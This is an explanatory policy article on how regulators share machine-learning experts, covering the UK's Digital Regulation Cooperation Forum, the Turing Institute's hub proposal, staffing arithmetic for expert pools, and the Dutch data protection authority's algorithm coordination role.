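# Shared technical units for regulators overseeing machine learning

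## Why would regulators share machine-learning experts?

A machine-learning system is software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Because banks use such systems to decide on loans and hospitals use them to read scans, much of the oversight falls to sector regulators, which are public bodies with legal powers over one field, such as finance, medicines or communications. Few sector regulators can employ enough people who can test these systems. A shared technical unit is any standing arrangement that lets several regulators use the same technical experts, tools or tests. The UK, the Netherlands and the European Union each have some version of one, but they differ a good deal in who employs the experts and who decides what they work on.

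Several regulators can have a claim to oversee one system, such as a chatbot that helps people with their money. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, and in March 2026 it updated its perimeter report, which describes what it does and does not regulate. The FCA noted that consumers increasingly ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude for help with financial decisions. The answers are not regulated advice, and if they go wrong, consumers cannot turn to the Financial Ombudsman or to the scheme that compensates customers of failed firms. But a chatbot that a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter".

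*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, found that around 26% of people trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to redress. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Mills also thinks a chatbot that keeps adapting its recommendations may start to look like a regulated adviser, and he advised the FCA to consider within three to six months whether to "secure and adapt" its regulatory perimeter.

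Suppose a firm launches a chatbot that reads a customer's bank transactions and suggests a savings account. The FCA will ask whether the suggestion suits the customer. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, will ask whether the firm may use the transactions in that way. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has an interest if the chatbot quietly ranks some banks' products above others, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, may have one if scam promotions reach people through the service. These four regulators belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary body. In a similar real case, a business asked about using AI to assist financial advisers, and the FCA and the ICO wrote a joint answer, the DRCF's *FCA Authorisation and Data Protection Considerations for Firms using AI*. AI agents, which plan and act on their own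 across several platforms, widen the overlap. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, which summarises a DRCF paper of March 2026, they can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at once.

All four regulators would want to know much the same things about the savings chatbot: which model it runs on, what data goes in, how it handles awkward questions, and what changed in the last update. Each would need the same kind of expert to find out.

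### What the experts are for

A regulator needs technical expertise from its first letter to the firm. If it asks for "the algorithm", it may get a sales brochure, or several gigabytes of numbers that its staff cannot open. A technical expert would ask for the model's version history, the standing instructions the firm gave it, the tests the firm ran before launch, and the conversation logs on, for example, pension transfers. The expert can then test the system directly, since the firm's documents mostly describe how it should behave.

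A firm's evidence can be hard to evaluate. If a firm reports that its chatbot is right 97% of the time, the regulator needs to know who picked the questions, and whether the other 3% of answers are harmless slips or advice to cash in a pension early. Von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, argues that regulators who cannot evaluate such claims themselves "become dependent on the very actors they oversee". Drawing on earlier work on regulatory capture, Von Knebel adds that even weak capture leaves policy well short of what it could achieve, and that strong capture can be worse than having no regulation. Regulators also need technical people to help write rules, because a firm can only show that it complies with a requirement if there is some way to measure compliance, and lawyers drafting alone will not always know whether there is.

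Regulators need more than machine-learning expertise. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), the authorities that run sandboxes, schemes in which a firm tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, have to combine technical understanding with knowledge of regulation and of fundamental rights. Sandboxes for financial technology have already proved extremely labour-intensive. One person rarely has all the knowledge required, which is an argument for sharing experts and, for reasons given later, also against it.

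### Evaluation, audit, assurance and access

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. A small example of what such a test can show comes from the Guardian, as retold in PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users that they could put £25,000 into an ISA, a tax-free savings account with a limit of £20,000. A regulator would ask a chatbot hundreds of such questions, each in several wordings and several times over, because the answer can vary between attempts. This would produce a measurement, such as an error rate of 4% on tax questions, and the regulator would still have to decide separately whether that rate breaks any rule.

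An audit checks a system or a firm against a stated requirement and reports whether it complies. For the savings chatbot, the requirement might be the FCA's rule that financial promotions be clear, fair and not misleading. An auditor could use the ISA tests as evidence, but would also want to know who approved the launch and what the firm did when complaints came in. Britain's regulators are still learning how to do this. DRCF (2026) describes an internal group where they share experience of auditing regulated firms' AI systems.

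Assurance is the wider set of checks, including private ones, that support a claim about a system. A firm might hire outside testers, obtain a certificate against the management standard ISO 42001, and show the test results and certificate to a bank considering its chatbot. In September 2025, the UK government press release *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* described the aim as independent scrutiny that does not leave developers "to mark their own homework". It announced an £11 million fund for new assurance tools and promised to set out what access to models and systems assessors will need.

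What an examiner can find depends on their level of access. With outputs only, the examiner can question the chatbot as a customer would and catch it giving the wrong ISA limit. With logs and documents, they can find out how many customers received the wrong limit and whether the firm knew. With the model's internals and training records, they can look for the cause, such as a developer training the model on out-of-date tax pages or rewarding it for steering people towards particular products. A savings firm often cannot open up the internals even if it wants to, because it rents the model from a developer who keeps them and may not be licensed by the FCA.

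### Five ways to share

Regulators can share this kind of work through a cooperation forum, a coordinating supervisor, an expert pool, secondments (temporary loans of staff) or a government AI institute. The table gives the usual form of each, but real bodies often mix them.

| Arrangement | Who employs the experts | Who holds the legal powers | Who sets the priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation forum, such as the DRCF | Each member regulator | Each member, in its own field | The members, by agreement |
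| Coordinating supervisor, such as the Dutch data protection authority (AP) | The coordinator employs a central team; other regulators keep their own staff | Each regulator, in its own field | The coordinator proposes a common agenda; each regulator chooses its own cases |
| Expert pool, such as the EU's for national AI authorities | A host body, or the experts' own universities and firms | The authority that calls on the pool | The authority asks; the host and its budget decide how much it gets |
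| Secondment | Usually the home organisation | The regulator that borrows | The borrower, while the loan lasts |
| Government AI institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | The institute | Regulators or ministers, seldom the institute | The institute and its parent department |

These arrangements transfer hardly any legal power. The DRCF's *Untangling the regulatory landscape* (2025) describes the forum's part in work on fraud as "supportive, non-enforcement", and a borrowed data scientist or an institute's test team has much the same role. They can find that a chatbot misleads people, but a regulator has to decide what to do about it. The arrangements do differ in the last column, which may matter more to a small regulator than the other two because it determines whose chatbot gets tested first.

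### The Turing study and its hub

Before ChatGPT came out, British regulators were already saying they wanted to share experts. *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) reports on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and remits. The government's Office for AI commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. A working group of regulators convened by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gave feedback throughout. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, no single list of UK regulators existed, so the researchers first had to compile one. It ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which oversees people who shoe horses. The researchers also piloted a survey tool to measure how ready each regulator was for AI.

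Interviews revealed gaps in readiness at three levels. System-level readiness concerns the regulators as a group, including whether they coordinate and whether anyone covers the risks that fall between them. Organisational readiness concerns a single regulator's leadership, money and ability to take in new knowledge. Participant readiness concerns the skills of individual staff. Gilbert + Tobin reports that organisational gaps came up most, and that interviewees largely blamed a lack of strong senior leadership. The interviewees also lacked a common vocabulary. One complained, "People are talking about the same thing but in different ways".

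Aitken and colleagues proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub, which would map risks and gaps in the rules, train staff, build shared AI tools for regulators, and help them share people and equipment. Membership should be voluntary, with strong incentives to join, and the host should be politically independent and already respected for its expertise in AI. The hub should be as easy for small regulators to use as for large ones, and it should build on existing forums instead of duplicating them. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the regulators unanimously rejected a single AI regulator for the whole economy, and they did not want a coordinating unit inside central government either, for fear of losing their independence. An academic host appealed to them as a "safe space". The report cites PEReN, a French national centre that supplies data science to the regulators of digital platforms,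 as a working example.

The interviews are decent evidence that regulators felt short of expertise and would have welcomed help, but weaker evidence that a hub was the right help. They record what staff say they lack, and staff who say they lack resources have an interest in the answer. The institute that wrote the report may also have had an interest in recommending a hub, since it closely resembles the ideal host the report describes.

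### What became of the proposal

The UK government did not build the hub. Thomas and Krook's *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean for UK AI regulation?* notes that the 2023 white paper on AI regulation cited the Turing research. The white paper also suggested a central pool of experts. In the public consultation that followed, most respondents agreed that a pooled team would be the most effective way to close the gaps in regulators' abilities. The government's February 2024 reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, nevertheless dropped the pool in favour of a £10 million fund for regulators' technical skills. According to the reply, regulators had said that they needed tools and skills for their own domains and that support should respect their independence.

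On the face of it the regulators had changed their minds since 2022. I̶t may be simpler than that.

In 2022 they had asked for an independent hub and objected to a unit inside central government. They probably saw a "central pool" as closer to the government unit than to the independent hub.

The money was modest. Thomas and Krook, who worked at the Turing Institute, welcomed the fund but warned that regulators would need more. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* records that ministers were still working out how to distribute it some months later and expected to allocate it by the end of the 2025/26 financial year. In September 2025 the UK government announced £2.7 million for regulators' AI capability. The projects it listed included a tool to help the energy regulator Ofgem approve clean energy infrastructure faster, and AI to help the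 Civil Aviation Authority analyse accident reports. The Turing study had also wanted regulators to use AI, but these projects do little to help a regulator test somebody else's system. The same week, DRCF (2025) reported an £800,000 grant for a digital library that helps innovators navigate the rules.

The Turing research led to *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool*, a report and an Excel workbook that a regulator can use to grade its own abilities at three levels of detail. The tool helps each regulator identify the expertise it lacks but leaves it to find the experts alone. Government policy has also asked regulators to act individually. In January 2026 the UK government wrote to 19 regulators asking each to publish its own plan for AI. However, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2026) pointed to the DRCF as the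 place where regulators already collaborate.

### How many people would a pool save?

Whether the government lost much by dropping the pool depends partly on arithmetic. The figures here are illustrative and don't describe a real regulator.

Suppose eight regulators each need one machine-learning expert on average, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the swing) of one. A careful regulator hires two experts, enough to cover the average plus one standard deviation, so eight regulators staffing separately employ 16.

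A pool has to cover the total. The average total is eight, and its standard deviation depends on ρ, the correlation between any two regulators' needs, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. The variance of the total is 8 + 56ρ: one unit for each regulator, plus ρ for each of the 56 ordered pairs. Staffing to the same margin therefore takes

8 + √(8 + 56ρ) experts.

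If the regulators' needs are unrelated, that comes to about 11. It rises to 14 at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1 it is 16, so sharing saves nothing.

The pool's advantage in quiet times goes beyond its smaller headcount, because an idle expert at one separately staffed regulator can't help another. If cases arrive independently and at random, following a Poisson distribution, at least one of the eight separate regulators is short of people about 49% of the time, even though they have 16 experts between them. The pool of 11 is short about 11% of the time.

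However, regulators may well need experts at the same time. Mills warns that financial firms' shared reliance on similar models and suppliers could create common points of failure. If hospitals and broadcasters rely on the same models, a bad update to one of them could lead several regulators to request experts from the pool in the same week. This would remove the saving from averaging. But the formula is based on each regulator's job being separate, and in that week their work would overlap, so a shared team could save time by not repeating it, provided that the regulators can legally share the results. For example, if half of every inquiry consisted of identical tests on the same model, eight separate inquiries would use eight experts' time, whereas a shared team could run the common half once and then the eight sector halves, using the time of four and a half experts.

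The smallest regulators have a different reason to share. The Farriers Registration Council might need an expert for only a few days a year, which is too little work for a permanent post. Sharing would be worthwhile for a regulator of that size even if every regulator's needs rose and fell at the same time.

### The case against pooling

The arithmetic also depends on experts being interchangeable. They are not, and this is the strongest reason to doubt a pool. A generalist can establish that a scan-reading system misses 2% of tumours, but knowing whether those are the tumours that kill people takes someone who has worked with radiologists. Similarly, an error rate for the savings chatbot counts a wrong ISA limit and a wrong pension transfer equally, though the pension error does a customer far more harm. An expert who moves between sectors every few months may never learn such things, and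 the regulators told ministers more or less this before the February 2024 decision.

Small members also worry about having to wait behind large ones. When all the experts are busy, a large regulator facing a scandal will usually have a stronger claim on the next one free, or at least press its claim harder. The Turing study's condition that the hub serve regulators of every size was meant to address this, but it is hard to meet when membership is voluntary, because large regulators have the least need to join. The CMA, for example, already has a data unit that has built machine-learning tools to spot possible breaches of consumer law. If the large regulators stay out, the others don't have to compete with them for experts, but the smaller pool saves less. A pool of eight equal regulators with unrelated needs saves about 32% of the staff, compared with 25% for a pool of four.

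Each regulator can keep a specialist who knows its sector and still draw on a shared pool of people who build tests, run them at scale and know the models well. Suppose, in the same illustration, that each of the eight regulators keeps one expert, who is never lent out, and the pool covers only the work that exceeds what that person can do. If cases arise independently and at random, the pool needs about five people, which makes 13 in all. That is two more than full pooling requires and three fewer than if each regulator worked alone. I think most regulators would consider the two extra salaries worth paying to have someone in-house who knows what to ask the pool for. A small regulator would still do well to agree, before it joins, on who gets help first when all eight need it at once.

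## What does the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum share?

The four regulators in the DRCF agree on a yearly programme of joint work and supply most of the people to carry it out. The forum has no pool of testers, so there is no queue for its experts. The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set it up in the summer of 2020, and the FCA, until then an observer, became a full member in April 2021. In September 2026 the ICO became the Information Commission, led by a board and with the same functions, but the forum still uses the old initials.

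In its first annual report, the DRCF set out to find practical ways to share knowledge, people and resources, giving AI and data analysis as examples. Pooling knowledge and resources is also one of the six objectives in its *Terms of Reference* (2022). Since then the forum has produced a lot of joint research and advice, but much less that would help a regulator get a particular system tested.

### How the forum decides

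The chief executives of the four regulators set the forum's direction. They meet quarterly and elect a chair from among themselves each year. They also appoint the DRCF's own chief executive, currently Kate Jones, who runs a small core team and answers to them. Each regulator provides senior sponsors for individual projects and directors who look after its priorities in the yearly workplan. Disagreements within a project go first to the sponsors and then to the directors.

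Nearly all important decisions need unanimous agreement, including setting the workplan and budget, admitting a new member and closing the forum. Even a unanimous decision cannot "direct or compel" a member. A regulator that wants to leave must give notice of three months or until the end of the current workplan, whichever is longer.

The members split the costs equally unless they all agree otherwise. This is a greater burden for the ICO than for the FCA, which is several times its size. In return, the larger members can't outvote the ICO on what the forum works on, which partly addresses a small regulator's worry that its projects will wait behind those of larger ones. But any member can also block a project that the other three want.

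A House of Lords committee thought this too weak. In December 2021 it recommended giving the forum a statutory basis, an independent chair and the power to resolve conflicts between members. Rijo (2026) reports in *DRCF*, an explainer for the marketing news site PPC Land, that the government refused in March 2022, arguing that such a body might confuse regulators' independence and accountability. So if the FCA wanted the savings chatbot to look at more of a customer's transactions to make more suitable suggestions, and the ICO wanted it to look at fewer, the forum could help them discuss the disagreement but could not settle it.

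The core team had 16 members, according to the DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025). By May 2026 it had grown to around 20, a figure Rijo takes from the Institute for Government, a think tank. Some staff are on loan from the member regulators, and others are employed through arrangements with Ofcom, which also provides much of the back-office support. The team mainly supports projects. According to the DRCF, the subject experts on each project come from the four regulators, which work in twos, threes or all together as needed.

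Each member keeps its legal powers and remains accountable for using them. The terms of reference create no common case file, and the law limits what one regulator can tell another about a firm. Most technical staff also stay with their own regulator. If the FCA needed an Ofcom engineer to test the savings chatbot next week, it would have to ask Ofcom, because it can't assign one through the DRCF.

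### Lessons on auditing

The forum first addressed auditing in a 2022 report on algorithms, which distinguished several types of audit and considered what part regulators might play in them. In 2024, after reviewing the sector and interviewing some of the main providers, it published findings on private firms that sell AI assurance, such as testing a system against set benchmarks. Members could learn from the two projects what kinds of audit exist and who sells them, but to conduct an audit a regulator also needs staff who have done one or can learn from people who have.

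The four regulators compare experience in an internal group called the AI Audit Skill Share group. According to the DRCF, the group's members met in November 2025 to review each regulator's legal powers to investigate how firms develop or deploy AI, and to identify what these powers have in common. In March 2026 they discussed using formal information-gathering powers to audit AI systems, including in technically complex cases, and how to word requests to firms to get more useful answers.

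Sharing knowledge of what to ask for can save a regulator weeks. A regulator that asks for "the algorithm" may get only a sales brochure. Another regulator's staff may already know which request would have produced the version history and the test results, and copying that request takes almost no effort.

During 2026 the group plans to explore live and synthetic tests across sectors. A live test usually means examining a system in actual use, and a synthetic test means feeding it invented cases. For the savings chatbot, a synthetic test might use 500 made-up customers and their bank transactions. A live test could show what real customers ask and what the chatbot tells them, but the regulator would need access to the firm's system and perhaps to personal data. The group intends to discuss access to systems and datasets, and when a test would be out of proportion to the risk. The DRCF says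 it will look at practical approaches "at a high-level", so the work is unlikely to produce a finished test kit.

The members also exchange methods for their own AI tools. In the year to June 2026 they held six sessions on generative AI, which the DRCF (2026) has summarised. The tools themselves belong to individual members. The CMA, for instance, has developed an AI agent that browses websites as a shopper would, looking for possible breaches of consumer law, such as compulsory fees that appear only late in the checkout. This work recently helped the CMA to open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to a hundred others. The FCA tried using language models to find obstacles that websites put in customers' way. The models completed many audits quickly, but they needed careful instructions and sometimes misinterpreted web pages, so people still had to check the results.

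Some of these methods would also work for auditing a firm. Several members evaluate their own AI tools by writing test questions, preparing reference answers from source documents and scoring the tool's replies against set criteria, with a pass mark. A regulator could test the savings chatbot in the same way. The members found that preparing the questions and reference answers takes a lot of time, so a common bank of them is an obvious thing to share. The sessions covered how to build such tests, but the DRCF does not report that the members have built a common bank.

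### Has the forum audited a system jointly?

The DRCF seems to have shared auditing methods without carrying out a joint audit. Its 2024/25 annual report doesn't describe one, and neither does the summary of the 2025/26 report on its *Annual Reports* page, which lists pooled research, events, two papers on AI and a new series of meetings with industry. A week before the 2025/26 report came out, the DRCF described the audit group's activities as sessions for comparing powers and experience.

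A joint investigation could have escaped notice. Regulators often keep live cases confidential, and the DRCF warned in its 2024/25 report that the report did not capture all the cooperation between members. Fieldwork inside regulators is also still rare, according to Kretschmer and Schlesinger, who say they had unusual access when they studied the DRCF for a 2026 article in the journal *Policy & Internet*.

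The closest thing to joint scrutiny in the 2024/25 report concerns Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of changes to how advertisers can track people in the Chrome browser. Google had made commitments about these changes to the CMA alone, but the CMA and the ICO jointly monitored the commitments' effectiveness, considering both competition and privacy. The case concerned the design of a browser and an advertising market more than the behaviour of a machine-learning model.

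Regulators that share only methods still duplicate much of their work. In the earlier illustration, half of each inquiry consisted of identical tests on the same model. If all four DRCF members investigated the savings chatbot separately, they would use four experts' time, even if they shared methods. If they ran the common tests once for all four inquiries, they would use two and a half experts' time.

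### Joint research and the £200,000 saving

The forum has gone further in sharing research, where the members can buy one study instead of several. In 2024/25 it published a survey of 4,000 consumers about generative AI. About 92% had heard of it, and 70% wanted developers to do more to stop their tools creating harmful content. The forum also commissioned a survey of 750 organisations that develop or deploy generative AI. Other projects draw on the members' own staff. The DRCF's *AI Regulation* page describes workshops where regulators compared what fairness and transparency mean in each of their fields. That could help later audits, because regulators need to know whether they mean the same thing by fairness before they can share a test for it.

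In its workplan for 2026/27, the DRCF (2026) announced a Research Lab. The lab's announced task is to coordinate the four regulators' research agendas and support a yearly programme, not to test models. The workplan also includes research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks. In its *Call for Input* for the consumer project, the DRCF asked regulators, consumer groups and civil society for evidence on how people approach the risks of generative and agentic AI.

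In its 2024/25 report, the DRCF estimated that joint AI research alone "likely saved each regulator £200k". It did not show its calculation or say which studies it had counted or what they cost.

A saving of £200,000 per member is plausible if each of the four members would otherwise have bought the same research alone. If they split the bill equally, each saves three quarters of the price. The research would then have cost about £267,000, a believable price for two large surveys and some interviews, and each member would have paid about £67,000. The total saving would be £800,000.

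But all four regulators probably would not have bought all the research on their own. If only two would have, those two save £200,000 each, while the other two each spend £67,000 on research they would otherwise have gone without. The net saving is then about £267,000, a third of the headline total. The extra research may still be worth having, but it is not money saved. The four also may not all have paid for every study. A DRCF list of papers names only the FCA and the CMA as having commissioned a study, published in July 2024, of how consumers use and understand generative AI.

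The forum could make part of the savings estimate easy to check by publishing the invoices and who paid them. What each regulator would have done alone will always be a matter of judgement, though budgets from before the joint projects would help. The estimate also appears to leave out the cost of running the forum. If each of the 16 people in the core team cost £75,000 a year, a figure assumed here for illustration, each member's quarter share would be £300,000. Research savings of £200,000 would cover two thirds of that, and the forum's other work would have to justify the remaining £100,000.

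### The AI and Digital Hub

The forum's most expensive experiment of recent years was the AI and Digital Hub, a 12-month government-funded pilot that opened in April 2024. Businesses with a new AI or digital product could ask for free, informal advice if their question concerned at least two of the four regulators and the product promised some benefit to the public. The joint answer from the FCA and the ICO about financial advisers, mentioned earlier, came out of this pilot.

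The annual report counted 17 organisations that received advice, but the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) gives a final count of 20. The Hub received 30 applications, answering nine in full and giving partial help on 11. The others did not meet the criteria or did not proceed, in some cases because the applicant stopped replying. Most applicants were small or very small businesses, and most asked about AI. The forum also published eight anonymised case studies so that other firms could use the advice.

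The Hub had promised answers within eight weeks, but accepted applications took 93 to 169 days, or 13 to 24 weeks if these are calendar days. Some of the delay arose because applicants did not always know enough about the rules to ask a clear question, and some because regulators were still writing guidance on the subject. The forum's structure also caused delays. One regulator led on each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve the draft through its own procedure, and they differed in how much risk they would accept in informal advice. Staff shortened the process during the year by talking to applicants earlier and sharing rougher drafts with one another.

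Policy and legal specialists worked on the Hub's answers, and the Hub gave advice but did not test products. Its delays therefore may not predict how a shared testing team would perform. Four legal teams have to agree on the wording of a joint answer. With a shared test, the FCA and the ICO would still have to agree on what to test, but they could draw different conclusions from the same measured error rate for a chatbot.

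The pilot cost £1,269,248, including £256,009 to set it up. That is about £63,000 for each organisation helped, but the average is a harsh measure of a pilot because the set-up costs would not recur in a second year, and firms that never applied could read the case studies.

The DRCF commissioned an independent evaluation from the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services (CSES), a consultancy, which drew on interviews, documents and feedback. Businesses reported that they understood the rules better, felt more confident and saved time and money. One had made the UK a priority market after receiving advice. *Regulation isn't a roadblock* (Jones, 2025) quotes another applicant, who said the Hub had extended their questions into areas "I didn't know I needed to ask about". These are self-reports from a small number of participants, so they show that businesses valued the advice but not how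 much of their later success was due to it. CSES also found that the regulators had gained confidence in working with one another, a benefit that may outlast individual pieces of advice.

### From single cases to themes

CSES recommended that the Hub continue on a modestly larger scale. It favoured sorting queries by topic, separating simple questions from complex ones and allowing more than eight weeks where necessary. It thought the best value would come from combining an improved advice service with other activities, such as regulatory sprints, which are short, intensive pieces of work on one problem.

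The DRCF launched the pilot's successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, in October 2025. The new hub invites many firms to discuss a theme, whereas the pilot started from one firm's question. For the first theme, agentic AI, the DRCF issued a call for input, then held a webinar, policy sessions and two roundtables, in London and Edinburgh (DRCF, 2026). Firms told the regulators that AI agents act faster than existing checks can review their actions, and suggested releasing new capabilities in steps and monitoring them in real time. They also suggested that an agent's permission to act should expire with its task, so an agent looking for a mortgage would stop once the customer has one.

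The new model spreads the regulators' time over many more businesses than one-to-one advice did, including larger ones such as Salesforce and Skyscanner, but it gives a small firm less help with its own product. The DRCF said in October 2025 that it would continue to offer informal advice under the new model, but its account of the first series is almost entirely about group discussions.

The four regulators have continued to work together on agentic AI. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement published on 30 October, explains how existing rules apply to personal AI agents and how the regulators will keep cooperating on them. On 16 November the regulators also wrote to ministers about these agents, and their letter (DRCF, 2026) includes their expectations of firms that bring such agents to market. Firms can now read a common statement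 from all four regulators before launching an agent, but a regulator that doubts a particular agent meets those expectations still has to find someone to test it.

### Regulators outside the forum

The DRCF's four members oversee only some uses of machine learning. A hospital system that reads scans, for example, is mainly the responsibility of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the Care Quality Commission, neither of which is a member. Both are among the 13 non-member regulators that the forum invites to quarterly roundtables. The others include the Bank of England, the Gambling Commission, the Electoral Commission and non-state bodies such as Impress, which regulates some news publishers. In 2024/25 participants discussed regulators' own use of technology, AI governance and new legislation.

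Some non-members take a larger part. The Bank of England, the energy regulator Ofgem and the Equality and Human Rights Commission contributed to the forum's work on AI transparency. The audit group also invites regulators outside the forum to contact it about joining, which may be the most useful offer for a regulator that has never audited an AI system. The forum's graduate secondments and mentoring scheme, by contrast, mostly move people and skills among members.

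Full membership is harder to get. It is open to independent public bodies whose statutory powers over digital services overlap significantly with those of existing members, and all four members must agree to admit a new one. The MHRA might not qualify as independent, since it is an agency of the health department. Non-members can learn from the forum and contribute to its projects, but they have no vote on the workplan.

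### Canada and Australia

Similar forums elsewhere have not set up shared testing either. Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) brings together the regulators for competition, communications, privacy and online safety. Unlike the DRCF, it has no financial regulator. Its technical work includes 2023 papers on the harms of algorithms and on large language models, which review existing knowledge without testing a company's system. In its 2024–25 report, DP-REG describes how members cooperated on their own consumer research and helped with the competition regulator's long inquiry into digital platforms.

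Canada's forum is newer, founded in 2023 by the competition, privacy and communications regulators. It too began without a financial or medical regulator, and its members cooperate while keeping their own powers. The same year, the DRCF launched an international network for exchanging experience of digital regulation. The British, Australian and Canadian forums belong to it, and Ireland and the Netherlands also take part.

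## How does the Dutch algorithm coordinator work with sector supervisors?

The Netherlands has a forum much like the DRCF, but since January 2023 it has also funded its data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), to coordinate the other regulators. This task covers algorithms in every sector, including algorithms that use no personal data.

The task grew partly out of the childcare benefits scandal. Over several years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay large sums. It chose whom to check partly by using a self-learning risk model, in which not having Dutch nationality counted as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and that December the next coalition promised a watchdog to guard against discrimination, arbitrariness and lack of transparency in algorithms.

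### A watchdog without new powers

The interior ministry spent much of 2022 asking regulators and other experts what the watchdog should do. The state secretary reported the results in the letter to parliament that set out the new task, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). In 2019, a consultancy had found no gaps in regulators' legal powers over government algorithms and had advised against a separate supervisor for the time being. Many of the experts in 2022 also thought that no single body could supervise all algorithms, because judging the risks takes knowledge of the sector. They preferred a body that would help existing regulators work together, look for risks that cross sectors and explain the rules.

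The experts had little enthusiasm for more ambitious plans. They thought a new complaints desk would confuse citizens, who already had many to choose from, and they doubted that a shared database of complaints would justify its cost. Few wanted the coordinator to supply technical facilities such as test data, or to recruit new graduates. The coordinator therefore started without the functions that would have made it most like a shared testing team.

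The AP set up a new department, the algorithm coordination directorate, to identify and analyse risks that cross sectors, improve cooperation between regulators, and agree on joint explanations of the rules. Other regulators kept all their powers. A motion by the MP Leijten (2023), *Motie van het lid Leijten*, noted that the AP was not really an algorithm supervisor and would have to work as an "expertise centre".

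### Budget and staff

According to the Dutch government's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris* of December 2023, the directorate received €1 million in 2023, €2 million in 2024 and €3 million in 2025, and is due €3.6 million a year from 2026. The AP's whole budget for 2025 was about €49 million.

The founding letter gives no staff numbers. When the coordinator started, the trade magazine Computable reported that it had a team of 15, which would have to grow to several dozen once new European rules arrived. If the first year's €1 million paid for all 15 people, that was about €67,000 each, with nothing left for computing or outside testers. At the same cost per person, €3.6 million would pay for 54 people, or fewer if salaries have risen.

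From 2023 the AP received a separate €2.61 million a year to supervise algorithms that process personal data. In this role it can investigate and fine organisations. For the first two years, this budget was larger than the coordination budget.

### Meetings and joint guidance

The Dutch forum brings together the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and the regulators for competition and consumers, financial markets, and the media. Its chamber for algorithms and AI, which other regulators also attend, first met in May 2023 and had met more than ten times by February 2025, according to the AP's *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI*, a position paper for the Dutch senate. That is about one meeting every two months.

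The digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI), whose work includes the security of telecoms networks, chairs a second, larger working group of more than 20 supervisors. In a 2024 paper, the RDI described how the group exchanges knowledge about AI in supervision. The RDI also runs its own AI safety and security laboratory, so the AP is not the only possible source of shared technical help.

The seven regulators who met the state secretary in March 2023 broadly agreed that they needed to coordinate, but some warned that they already sat on too many committees. The central bank, the RDI and the financial markets authority (AFM) pointed out that they had long supervised algorithms. A new coordinator was less useful to them than to an inspectorate supervising its first machine-learning system.

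Joint guidance started slowly. In its first year the directorate mostly advised ministries on new rules and explained its work at Dutch and international meetings. It also helped identify the legal requirements for a government handbook on using algorithms. By 2025 the AP was working with other supervisors on technical standards, AI literacy and banned uses of AI. The Dutch government (2025) acknowledged that AP advice had contributed to its first position on generative AI, in December 2023.

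### What the coordinator can see

The directorate's most visible product is a report on AI and algorithms in the Netherlands, which it has published about twice a year since July 2023. The report draws on the directorate's own surveys and information from other regulators, researchers and civil society. For one edition, the directorate surveyed 85 municipal organisations and found that many had only limited knowledge of how many algorithms they used. Fewer than one in ten local audit offices had investigated the subject in the previous five years. In early 2025, the national register listed about 700 government algorithms, but only 25 of them as high-risk AI systems, partly because organisations were unsure what counted as AI.

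Surveys like this are useful for finding gaps in what organisations know about themselves, but less useful for finding discrimination. A municipality that cannot count its algorithms is unlikely to know whether one of them treats people unfairly.

The sixth edition of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' (AP) *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (February 2026) has a chapter on AI in recruitment. Employers now use AI at many stages of hiring, from writing job advertisements to video interviews with virtual recruiters. Some have candidates play online games to make a first selection. The AP could not tell from the outside how some online assessments predict whether a person suits the job. In one example, the employer received more detailed results than the candidate, which makes it hard for a rejected candidate to challenge the outcome.

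An examiner can find problems like these with little more than a candidate's view of the system. The examiner would need the employer's logs to check whether a game rejects older applicants more often, and the developer's validation data to check whether high scorers do the job better. The AP also acknowledges that there is only a limited public overview of which recruitment systems exist and who uses them. Three years into the work, the coordinator still had no full public list of recruitment algorithms, which were one of the two examples the government gave in 2022 to justify the new task.

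In 2026 the AP plans to learn more, partly by checking whether online job platforms meet the transparency requirements of the EU's Digital Services Act. It can do this because the act gives it a supervisory role, which it does not have as coordinator.

The AP can also test systems that are open to the public. Around the 2025 parliamentary election, it examined AI chatbots' voting advice and concluded that the chatbots posed a risk to the information voters receive. Such tests require neither special access from the company nor help from another regulator.

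The report also rates the country's control of AI on nine measures. In February 2026 the AP rated progress on four as insufficient, up from two in the previous edition. The two that worsened were the legal framework and powers for supervising AI, and the technical standards that developers need. Another of the four was knowledge of incidents, which the AP says often remain hidden. The ratings are the AP's own judgements, and it has an obvious interest in how supervisory powers are rated.

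### The division of labour under the EU AI Act

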